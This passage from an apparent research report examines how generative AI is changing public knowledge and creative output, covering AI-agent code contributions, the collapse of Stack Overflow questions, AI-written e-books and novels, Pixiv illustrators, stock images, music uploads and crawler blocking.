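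These percentages describe only the projects that have written a policy, about one in eight of the 2,000. The policies show what maintainers want but not whether contributors obey. The most common measure against poor submissions is to close them quickly, which reduces the time each one takes but may discourage well-meaning beginners. Newcomers to Wikipedia were less likely to stay when volunteers rejected their early edits.

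The quality of submissions has improved in some projects. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text-based command windows, and estimates that 80 per cent of the changes people now propose involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. People used to report bugs, which he fixed if he found time. Now many send a fix as well.

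A larger study supports his impression. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 changes that coding agents had proposed to 489 Python projects by November 2025. Maintainers accepted 77 per cent of them, and the rate ranged from 38 per cent for the agent Devin to 90 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. Accepted changes from agents were no more likely than accepted human ones to introduce bugs. The acceptance rates may overstate the quality of the agents' work, because a maintainer who asks an agent for a change will probably accept it more readily than one from a stranger. The bug comparison leaves out the time people spent rejecting bad proposals.

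Raymond thought much free riding on open-source software came from the trouble of submitting a fix. AI reduces that trouble, which may help explain why projects such as curl and SwiftTerm receive more fixes. But AI can also make it cheaper to keep a fix private. In the earlier database example, if an agent could add the fix to each new version for $500 a year, the company would take eight years to recover the $4,000 cost of sharing it. If AI also cut the cost of sharing to $1,000, the company would recover it in two years. Maintainers have no easy way to count the fixes that companies keep private.

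### Is more code being published?

People are writing more code and putting more of it online. GitHub's 2025 annual report counted 121 million new repositories (project folders) and 36 million new users. Contributions to public projects rose by about 13 per cent. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites industry reports that the number of code changes on GitHub was on course to rise from about 1 billion in 2025 to 14 billion in 2026. That total does not show how much of the code is public.

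Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for traces of AI agents in more than 180 million repositories. They found that agents' recorded output grew from 75,000 changes a month in December 2024 to 320,000. The paper dates the second figure to mid-2025 in one place and to April 2026 in another, so the growth rate is uncertain. Both figures are minimums because many agents leave no trace. Searching for AI agents' accounts, a common method, found only 3.3 per cent of the changes that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to the agent Claude Code.

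Mockus reports in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) that AI agents' share of changes, excluding those by conventional bots, rose from 1.6 to 6.7 per cent in a single quarter in projects that had adopted them. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that about 30 per cent of GitHub projects, and 76 per cent of new ones, used agents in early 2026.

More AI-written code does not always mean much more code in total. Koren and colleagues cite research estimating that AI wrote about 29 per cent of American programmers' new Python functions at the end of 2024, but that adopting AI was associated with only 3.6 per cent more code contributions per quarter. AI was mostly writing code that people would otherwise have written themselves. The much faster growth of 2026 suggests that agents are now adding far more to the total.

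Many new repositories contain homework or abandoned experiments. Koren and colleagues analysed data on about 125 million GitHub repositories, of which only 10.3 million had ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like". About 3 per cent of 13.4 million projects in JavaScript, a language for web pages, had ever become a component of another project. A large increase in published code could therefore bring only a small increase in code that people use.

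### Is more code being maintained?

AI can help maintainers with much of their work, but it may also lead people to spend less time on maintenance. According to Scientific American, a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper found that AI could shift open-source developers' time from managing projects, including reviewing other people's code, to writing code.

Fang and colleagues found signs of wider participation in projects whose developers had published their conversations with AI assistants. After a project started using AI, it tended to have more active contributors, and the busiest few did a somewhat smaller share of the work. Code quality did not broadly decline. But the 1,240 projects had only 2,369 contributors, fewer than two each on average, so most were very different from curl or Linux. Young projects may also gain contributors for reasons unrelated to AI, although Fang and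 colleagues checked their results on 114 larger, more mature projects.

AI tools can speed up coding but make the code harder to maintain. Fang and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, who found that projects adopting the AI coding tool Cursor produced code faster for a short time, while its complexity increased for longer. Fang and colleagues also surveyed 25 developers, who considered other people's AI-written code harder to maintain than their own. The sample is too small to represent open-source developers in general, but the result fits the experience of maintainers who receive changes that the sender does not understand.

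The number of maintained packages could rise even as their share of all packages falls. Suppose people publish 1,000 packages a year and maintain 300 of them. If AI raises these numbers to 5,000 and 500, users gain 200 more maintained packages, but the maintained share of new packages falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Users who cannot tell which packages are maintained may be worse off, especially if they let an agent choose.

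On the available evidence, more code is being published, and well-known projects such as curl are fixing more faults with more contributors. There is no comparable evidence that more people are maintaining the obscure components that many products depend on. Those components matter most, because a small number of developers create nearly all the value that companies get from open-source software. Researchers could track the most widely used packages and measure how long each takes to fix a reported vulnerability and how many people can approve the fix. If AI is helping, fixes should arrive sooner without depending on fewer people. Download counts would not show whether this is happening, since OpenSSL was widely used during the two years that Heartbleed went unnoticed.

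## Knowledge made public by asking: Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Programmers need explanations of code as well as the code itself, and for more than a decade many of those explanations came from Stack Overflow. Suppose a programmer's script misreads the dates in a spreadsheet. She posts the error, and a stranger replies that the spreadsheet stores dates as numbers. She only wanted to fix her script, but anyone who has the same problem later can find the exchange through a search engine.

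A programmer who asks a chatbot may finish sooner, but nobody else learns anything from the exchange. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* points out that other people can't correct the answer or find it in an archive. Because volunteers can't answer a question that nobody posts, the public answer is lost even if they are all as willing to help as before.

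### A model of the by-product

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar built a model around this idea in 2026. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce it to a formula for next year's stock of public knowledge, G′:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe.

Here G is this year's stock, and δ is the share of it that goes out of date. e is the effort people put into solving problems, and λ is how much public knowledge each unit of effort produces.

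Suppose programmers spend 1,000 hours a year on new problems, each hour produces one public answer, and a tenth of all answers go out of date each year. The stock settles at 10,000 answers, because 1,000 new ones then replace 1,000 old ones each year. If AI halves the hours people spend, the stock shrinks towards 5,000. But it would stay at 10,000 if AI also doubled λ, the number of public answers each hour produces, for example by helping people turn a private fix into a public guide.

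In the full model, AI answers draw on the stock of public knowledge, so they get worse as it shrinks. That knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and the economists did not measure how sharply people cut it. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI itself adds nothing to public knowledge, because AI has predicted protein structures that any biologist can use.

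### The number of questions

Anyone can query Stack Overflow's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---:|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month fell by 47 per cent in the nearly nine years before ChatGPT's release, and the remaining number fell by 99 per cent in the nearly four years after. Almost half of the total drop, about 98,000 of 206,000 questions a month, came before the release.

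The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had more time to delete older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. Counts for recent months also differ between queries. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 for December 2025.

The site had problems before 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes growing criticism from 2018 of moderators who quickly closed beginners' questions. Around 2020 some developers moved to Discord and Telegram groups. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the rules on AI content may have contributed to the later fall.

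A rough calculation suggests how much of the decline these problems could explain. According to PPC Land, the site received 1.86 million questions in 2020 and 1.34 million in 2022, a fall of about 15 per cent a year. If that rate had continued from November 2022, the site would have received about 58,000 questions in September 2026 instead of 969. To account for the difference without ChatGPT, the earlier decline would have had to become much faster.

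### Evidence from the first six months

The early estimate that activity fell by 25 per cent comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with the Russian and Chinese sites and with two mathematics forums, which they included because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers) dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release.

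The 25 per cent figure is the relative fall by the end of that period. Over the six months, the average fall was 15 per cent for all posts and about 10 per cent for questions alone, though the figure for questions is less certain. Answers therefore seem to have fallen more than questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding because fewer developers were there to see the answers. They did not extend the comparison beyond mid-2023 because by then good language models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics.

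Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics with those from the same months a year earlier. They also found a marked decline in questions, and estimated that visits to the site fell by about 12 per cent, or a million people a day. With this method, anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of ChatGPT.

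Posts on the same topics in Reddit's programming communities did not detectably decline. Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. That explanation would also fit the increase in Reddit comments after Google introduced AI Overviews. But people also use Reddit to share news and career advice, so a steady number of posts does not prove that they asked as many technical questions as before.

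The two studies disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were most likely to leave. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that, relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by only about 8 per cent, while posts by people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by about a fifth.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

The number of questions has also fallen since ChatGPT's release. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, by Han and colleagues, covers 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. By the end of that period, the number was about 80 per cent below its earlier trend. Questions about the most widely used languages fell most steeply.

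Han and colleagues had a language model sort a random sample of 54,600 questions about Python into three levels of difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years after it, and intermediate ones from 53 to 35 per cent. Advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

These levels are partly a matter of judgement. Four trained people classified 324 questions and all agreed on only 124, which the researchers used to check the model. A second measure, the number of decision points in the code people posted, also rose, but only to about 5 per cent above its earlier trend across 13 languages. Questions became harder, although the change in the shares may exaggerate how much.

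When the paper describes difficult questions as increasing, it is referring to their share. A rise from 15 to 54 per cent still means fewer advanced questions if the total falls by more than about 72 per cent. Han and colleagues report difficulty only as shares, but applying these shares to the monthly counts for the whole site gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| Level | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
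|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

This assumes that other subjects had the same mix as Python, and the published shares don't add up to exactly 100 per cent. The number of advanced questions still clearly fell. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were advanced, that would be 94 per cent fewer than the estimate for November 2022.

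### Fewer duplicates

The most reassuring explanation is that the site had already answered the missing questions. Basic questions on well-covered topics did decline most. The public loses very little if a thousand people stop asking how to reverse a list in Python.

Early evidence suggests that the loss of duplicate and poor questions doesn't fully explain the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up only about 3 per cent of posts. If ChatGPT had mainly removed poor questions, the share with negative votes should have fallen, but it stayed flat. The 3 per cent probably understates the repetition, since many questions differ slightly from earlier ones but need no new knowledge to answer. A language model is good at adapting old answers to such questions. But this could explain the whole fall since November 2022 only if about 99 of every 100 questions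 asked at that time were unnecessary.

### Lost knowledge

Some useful explanations have probably not been written. A programmer who solves a new problem with an AI agent may tell nobody, so the next person has to solve it again. KIberblick describes the same thing within companies, where five colleagues ask their agents the same question and get five slightly different answers. They also don't see the comments that other people used to add on Stack Overflow, such as a warning that a solution stopped working in version 3.

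The loss may have been smaller for new subjects at first. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* examined people who had mainly answered questions before ChatGPT. In the year after its release, they asked roughly as many questions as before, and more of them were on new and emerging topics. However, the site was still receiving about 66,000 questions a month in 2023.

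The same people wrote fewer answers. Those who had mainly asked questions wrote more answers, but these were an imperfect replacement because they became more similar to ChatGPT's and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

It is unclear whether volunteers have also become less willing to help. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). But they may have had fewer questions to answer. A better test is whether questions of a given difficulty now take longer to get a good answer. If volunteers are as willing as before, they should answer the few remaining questions sooner, especially if Gans is right that people move to harder questions when AI answers the easy ones.

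Stack Overflow may also be losing future experts. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research by Du and colleagues on seven Stack Exchange sites. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while committed regulars hardly changed.

### Reasoning that has moved out of sight

Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people may instead be reasoning as much as before, but that their reasoning is now recorded in private chats, company wikis and AI companies' training data. Openly available explanations would then decline even if the total number did not. This resembles the "quasi-enclosure" that Vincent and Pham describe.

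Stack Overflow's own account partly supports this. Responding to reports that the site was dead, the company said that 64 per cent of respondents to its 2026 survey visited it less often for simple questions, and that developers were asking more advanced ones (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). But the survey had more than 30,000 respondents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), while the site was receiving about 1,000 questions a month, so most respondents cannot have been asking their advanced questions there.

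Stack Overflow now sells Stack Internal, which stores an organisation's knowledge for its own employees and AI agents. An explanation stored there may save a colleague hours, but students and rival firms can't read it. Stack Overflow is also testing an exchange where AI agents can share solutions and check one another's. If anyone could read those solutions, the exchange could restore some of the public knowledge that people's questions used to produce, because an agent that has just solved a problem can write up the answer with little extra work.

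Programmers could also have moved their discussions to another public site, such as GitHub, where people discuss bugs and proposed changes. The public would then have lost little. But *Coding Alone?* finds that the link between how much code developers produce and how much they take part in GitHub's public discussions has weakened. This makes a move to GitHub less likely, though it doesn't rule out a move to other public sites.

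### Evidence that would tell these explanations apart

Researchers could follow new problems, for which no earlier answer exists, because counting questions on one website cannot settle whether AI reduces public knowledge. For example, if a popular software library changes how it handles dates, they could record how many of the resulting problems have at least one correct public explanation after six months, whether on Stack Overflow, on Reddit, in a blog or in the official manual. They could then compare this with similar changes before 2022.

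If AI has only removed duplicate questions, the share of new problems with a public explanation should be about the same as before. A lower share would mean that explanations had either been lost or moved out of public view. To tell which, researchers could compare two equally capable AI models without web search, one trained partly on users' chats and the other only on public content. If the first became much better at the new problems, the knowledge would have moved to the AI company. If neither improved and programmers kept solving the same problems from scratch, the knowledge would have been lost.

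The comparison would miss anything that stays in company wikis or in chats that AI companies don't use for training. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that researchers make agreements with the organisations that hold these records, and track several public sites so that they don't mistake a move between sites for a loss.

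## Books and pictures since generative AI

New questions on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared since ChatGPT's release, but new books have multiplied. A count of new works combines three effects: newcomers start creating with AI, established creators use it to make more, and some creators stop.

Suppose 100 novelists each publish one book a year. After AI arrives, 15 stop, 10 use AI to publish three books each, and 75 still write one each without AI. Another 50 people who had never published use AI to write four books each. The total rises from 100 books to 305, while the number written without AI falls from 100 to 75. To separate these effects, researchers need to know who made each work and how.

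### Three times as many e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that monthly releases of e-books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. An earlier version from May 2026, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reports that releases were stable at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases of travel books increased ninefold and those of self-help books fivefold, while releases of education books did not increase.

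Reimers and Waldfogel counted English-language releases in 30 categories each month and drew about 160 random titles from each category and month, 331,360 in all. They weighted titles from larger categories more heavily so that the results would represent everything Amazon released.

They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these titles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They classed a book as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text in the preview. The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025.

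*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text. Pangram flagged almost nothing published before ChatGPT, so it probably produces few false alarms, but it is harder to know how much AI text it misses. The release counts provide a second check. If AI accounts for all the growth from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month, two-thirds of new books would be AI books, close to the share Pangram found. The number of human-written books would then have stayed at around 100,000 a month.

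Official records show no such rise up to 2024. American copyright registrations for books and similar works went from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, with ups and downs in between. The number of new ISBNs, the codes that identify books for sale, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. This does not contradict the Amazon figures, because people who self-publish e-books often don't register the copyright or get an ISBN. They also have less reason to register AI-written text, since American copyright covers it only where a person contributed enough of the expression.

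The number of ISBNs may have caught up since. Bowker, which issues them in the United States, counted more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, up 38.7 per cent from 2024. That implies about 2.5 million in 2024, more than the total of 2.37 million for all books, so the two counts must cover different things.

### What readers gain

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they used each book's number of ratings as a measure of readership. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so they estimated how many each would have six years after release. By this estimate, AI books would have 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

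More releases have not clearly produced better books at the top, although they could have, as with digital music, where nobody could predict the hits. In the categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-read new books each month did no better than before. Books ranked below the top 200 did better than earlier books at the same ranks.

To estimate the benefit to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel inferred how much people liked each book from its readership. They then compared the value of choosing from all of a year's new books with that of choosing only from those without AI text. The estimate depends on how interchangeable books are, because another thriller adds little for a reader who would have been as happy with last month's. In the May version, AI books raised the benefit by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Under other assumptions about interchangeability,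 the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent. The latest version gives no figure in its summary and describes the increase as modest.

The comparison treats every AI book as one that would not exist without AI. Some authors would have written their books anyway, so the true benefit is smaller.

### Established authors

To find out who was writing the AI books, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released in eight narrow categories, such as world history and fantasy, between 2008 and 2025. They ran the detector on recent books by more than 6,000 authors. Among authors who first published in 2023 or later, more than 40 per cent of books contained AI text. Among authors who had published earlier, the figure was about 10 per cent, and it was lower for the more successful authors.

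Differences between authors explain most of the gap in readership between books with and without AI text. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35 to 40 per cent as large.

Established authors kept publishing, and in 2024 they began to release more books. The paper's latest version adds that their output of books without AI text remained stable, so the increase came from books with AI text. However, the detector can only find AI in the finished text. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, 45 per cent said they used AI to help with their work. Many may have used it for things a preview would not reveal, such as research or plotting.

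### How novelists' sales are divided

Authors can keep writing for some time after their income starts to fall. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied income directly, using daily sales figures from a large publisher. They took a random sample of 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers, leaving out titles that had hardly sold. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector. None of the novels disclosed whether AI had written any of the text.

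The following shares cover sales before release and in the first 90 days after it:

| Share of text flagged as AI | Books | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

AI text is less common here than in Amazon's releases as a whole, partly because people use it less for fiction than for subjects like travel and computing. Novels in the bottom row sold less than average, but their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026.

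Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that these novels dilute the market, leaving each author with less. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19-fold, but revenue grew only ninefold. These growth figures are a poor measure of crowding because the study excludes novels published before 2023. Every novel in the first quarter was therefore less than three months old, but by the last quarter many were up to three years old and past their best sales.

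A fairer comparison uses each novel's earnings during its launch period. Among novels with no AI text, those released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, fantasy and horror, earnings rose by 35 per cent. AI text had reached that genre later and less than the others, which is consistent with dilution. But fantasy may have become more popular. Average earnings across the whole sample also rose in 2024 before falling in 2025, although the number of AI novels grew rapidly in both years. The study has no comparison group unaffected by AI.

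Some authors used AI to publish far more. One reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. But this was not typical of the 824 author names that Chakrabarty and colleagues followed for up to a year after their first novel with substantial AI text. Only 311 published more often than before. Among the 385 that went on to publish more such novels, 287 increased their output.

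### Illustrators on Pixiv

Unlike the novels on Amazon, the pictures on Pixiv are public content. Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post illustrations and comics in the style of manga and anime. The NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style, launched on 3 October 2022. The next month about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of new comics were. A comic has to keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel, and the generator could not do that reliably.

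Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of AI on people who had posted on Pixiv before the launch. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists' over the six months after the launch. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of these artists had switched to making mostly AI images, so switching explains very little of the fall.

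The most productive 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least productive half uploaded about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that beginners may have used AI for sketches or details, which would not show up in the data. They add that studies of professional and popular artists, which find larger falls of 21 to 38 per cent, may overstate the effect on artists in general.

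Money seems to matter too, though less clearly. Among artists who regularly linked to sites where they sold subscriptions or books, illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3 per cent relative to comic artists', compared with 9.4 per cent among other artists. But the first figure is larger because comic artists with something to sell posted more after the launch. Illustrators with something to sell maintained their uploads slightly better than other illustrators did, so the result doesn't show that those who depended on income were the quickest to stop.

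### Lost attention and direct competition

Kim and colleagues looked for two reasons why illustrators might post less. The first is that fewer people were looking at their work. Pixiv users can save a picture by bookmarking it, and the site records the date of each bookmark. After the launch, illustrations received about 30 per cent fewer bookmarks a month relative to comics, allowing for the age of each post. Bookmarks can lead to paying subscribers, and many artists enjoy them for their own sake. The comparison is imperfect, since bookmarks for illustrations had already begun to fall relative to comics in the two months before the launch, possibly because a very large comics fair that August had drawn attention to comic artists.

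The other reason is competition from AI images of the same subjects. Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from games, comics or films, and AI users favoured some franchises much more than others. Illustrators who mainly drew characters from the most affected franchises, such as the game *Genshin Impact*, lost more bookmarks per picture. Their uploads also tended to fall further, but a link that strong could arise by chance more than one time in twenty.

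The 15 per cent of illustrators most exposed to AI competition adapted by drawing characters from a wider range of franchises. Those whose usual subjects were popular with AI users also made less use of the tags, such as "black hair", that were most common on AI users' pictures.

The total number of illustrations probably still rose. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, established artists uploaded about 400,000 illustrations a month, so a drop of a tenth would mean about 40,000 fewer. Newcomers who mainly used AI uploaded roughly 115,000 a month, about 15 each, while an established illustrator uploaded one or two. The study does not estimate whether AI discouraged people from starting to draw.

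### Stock images

Stock-image sites sell photographs and illustrations to businesses and journalists. In December 2022, one of the largest announced that it would let artists sell labelled AI-generated images, except those containing real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared 1,446 search terms that would return AI images, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names that would not.

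*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the newest estimates from this work. Artists published 136 per cent more new images than they otherwise would have, but 15 per cent fewer images made without AI. Total sales rose by 82 per cent, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent. Buyers wanted more images, but they also bought AI images in place of other artists' work.

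The number of artists publishing images without AI fell by 29 per cent, while the number of images fell by about half as much. Probably either the artists who left this count had published less than average, or those who remained published more. The count also excludes artists who switched entirely to AI, so 29 per cent is not the share who gave up selling pictures.

Goldberg and Lam found that artists published about 14 per cent fewer images in the six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. The artists had not yet lost sales to newly permitted AI images, so expecting competition may have been enough to discourage them. Some may instead have moved to branded subjects, which would make the difference between the two groups look larger. But the main results were similar when Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to branded subjects whose pictures least resembled the others.

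It is less clear whether buyers gained much variety. Goldberg and Lam measured variety using software that describes each picture as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar pictures. In the 2025 version of their paper, they found that variety rose after AI images arrived, because these differed from what was already on sale. In the 2026 version, they added that AI images are heavily concentrated among a few kinds of picture. These findings can both be true, because the first picture of a glass tennis ball floating in space adds variety even if the next hundred add little. Artists who worked without AI moved into more specialised subjects.

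### Music uploads and listening

Music has had a similar increase in new work, but that work attracts much less listening. In January 2026 the French streaming service Deezer was receiving 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 39 per cent of all uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. By April it was receiving 75,000 a day, or 44 per cent, and in July AI tracks passed half of all uploads, as Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports.

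These figures imply that the number of other tracks stayed at about 95,000 a day between January and April. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and musicians made some of these tracks with partial help from AI.

Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening on the platform. Deezer classed 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent and refused to pay royalties on them. If that rate still held in 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would be less than half a per cent of all listening on the platform.

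Listeners may not be rejecting AI music, though, because Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million by October (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*), but people still come across them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data show that 57 per cent do.

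### Why books and pictures differ

The number of human-written books has held steady, while illustrators and stock-image artists have made fewer pictures without using AI. Part of this difference could come from the studies' methods. The picture studies measure a fall relative to a similar group, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel compare the number of human-written books with the number in earlier periods. If that number would have grown had AI not arrived, a steady number would still mean a loss. But releases had been flat for more than two years before ChatGPT, so there is little sign that AI interrupted any growth.

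The difference in who was counted does not explain it either. Kim and colleagues followed only established artists, while a count of all human-written books could stay level if newcomers replaced authors who left. But established authors also kept up their output of books without AI text.

Timing is a better explanation. AI could make convincing illustrations by late 2022, but it could not write a book that many people would read until later. A discouraged illustrator can stop posting the same week, while a novelist may finish a book that is already half written. The Pixiv data end in March 2023, so they show artists' first reaction but not whether the artists later recovered. The book data run to the end of 2025, but AI books reached a substantial readership only towards the end of that period.

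Buyers' reasons for choosing a work probably matter as well. Someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball for an article seldom cares who took it. But many readers look for the next book by an author they like, which protects established authors until AI users build a following of their own, as some already have. The most successful author name in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data had $1.7 million in sales, before Amazon's share, from eight novels with substantial AI text.

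If timing is the main reason, the number of human-written novels should fall first in the genres where their authors' earnings have fallen most. Researchers could test this by following the same authors for several more years and comparing genres with many AI novels to those with few. They would need to count books without AI text separately, because an author who switches to AI can publish more books while writing less.

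## Closing off open content, and paying for its use

A photographer who dislikes AI training can keep taking pictures but stop posting them where anyone can use them. The number of new pictures then stays the same, but the amount of public content falls. Another form of withdrawal is enclosure, such as moving free articles behind a paywall. The word comes from the fencing of common land for private gain (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026, *Mining the commons*). A fence can protect a pasture from overuse, but a paywall helps only if it brings in money for new work.

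### The anticommons

Hardin's pasture is overgrazed because nobody can keep anyone out. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described the opposite problem, the anticommons, in which so many people can refuse permission that a resource goes unused. He had noticed that shops in Moscow stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and any of them could block a lease.

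Suppose a historian wants to put 100 families' wartime diaries online, each covering a different week. A foundation will pay up to $10,000 for the complete set, and each family would be content with $40. Everyone would accept a deal at $100 each. But every family knows that it can stop the project, so each holds out for $150. The total is now $15,000, so the foundation withdraws and the diaries don't go online. Even if nobody haggles and each family is 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all 100 agree is only 37 per cent.

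A single refusal matters less in AI training, because a developer can leave out one text among millions. The cost of asking permission is a bigger obstacle. If it took $5 to trace and contact each of 10 million owners, a developer would spend $50 million before paying any of them. A large company might afford that, but a university laboratory could not.

### Photographers who stopped uploading

The clearest evidence of withdrawal comes from Unsplash, a site where people share photographs that anyone can use for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures were not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, but afterwards the photographers in it uploaded 37 to 40 per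 cent fewer new pictures than the others, and more of them left the site.

Nobody asked the photographers why, but their behaviour suggests they objected to the training. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, they were three times as likely as the others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. Professionals and people with more pictures in the release reacted most strongly. The gap widened after August 2022, when image generators became widely available.

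The photographers did not post more on Instagram, so they had not simply moved there. They may have taken as many pictures as before but kept them private or sold them elsewhere. The study is therefore better evidence of a loss of public content than of a drop in the number of pictures taken.

Few photographers had pictures in the release, so uploads to the whole site fell by only about 2 per cent. Peukert and colleagues also estimate how far uploads would have fallen if Unsplash had released its entire catalogue, but they give 39 per cent in one part of the paper and half in another. Both estimates rely on the assumption that photographers would react as strongly if everyone's pictures were released as they did when only a few people's were.

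### Blocking crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, so some sites also use technical blocks. The Open Data Institute (ODI) quotes an analysis of C4, a large collection of web text that developers use to train models. By 2024, more than 28 per cent of the most actively maintained sources in C4 had fully restricted the use of their text. These sites are the most likely to contain new information, and the figure would be lower for the web as a whole. Restrictions also can't remove what models have already learned.

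Cost is one reason to block crawlers, which make up much of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular articles, and Wikimedia stores copies of these on servers near them. A crawler that goes through the whole site also requests thousands of obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. Khattar and Kostakis complain that small donors were unwittingly subsidising this traffic, although Wikimedia already offered companies a more efficient way to get the text.

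A site that blocks crawlers can also lose readers, as seems to have happened to news publishers, and a publisher acting alone has little bargaining power. If ten newspapers report an election result and one blocks a chatbot's crawler, the chatbot can answer from the other nine. The tenth loses its chance of a link and gains nothing. A newspaper with an exclusive interview has more bargaining power.

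### Barriers that also stop readers

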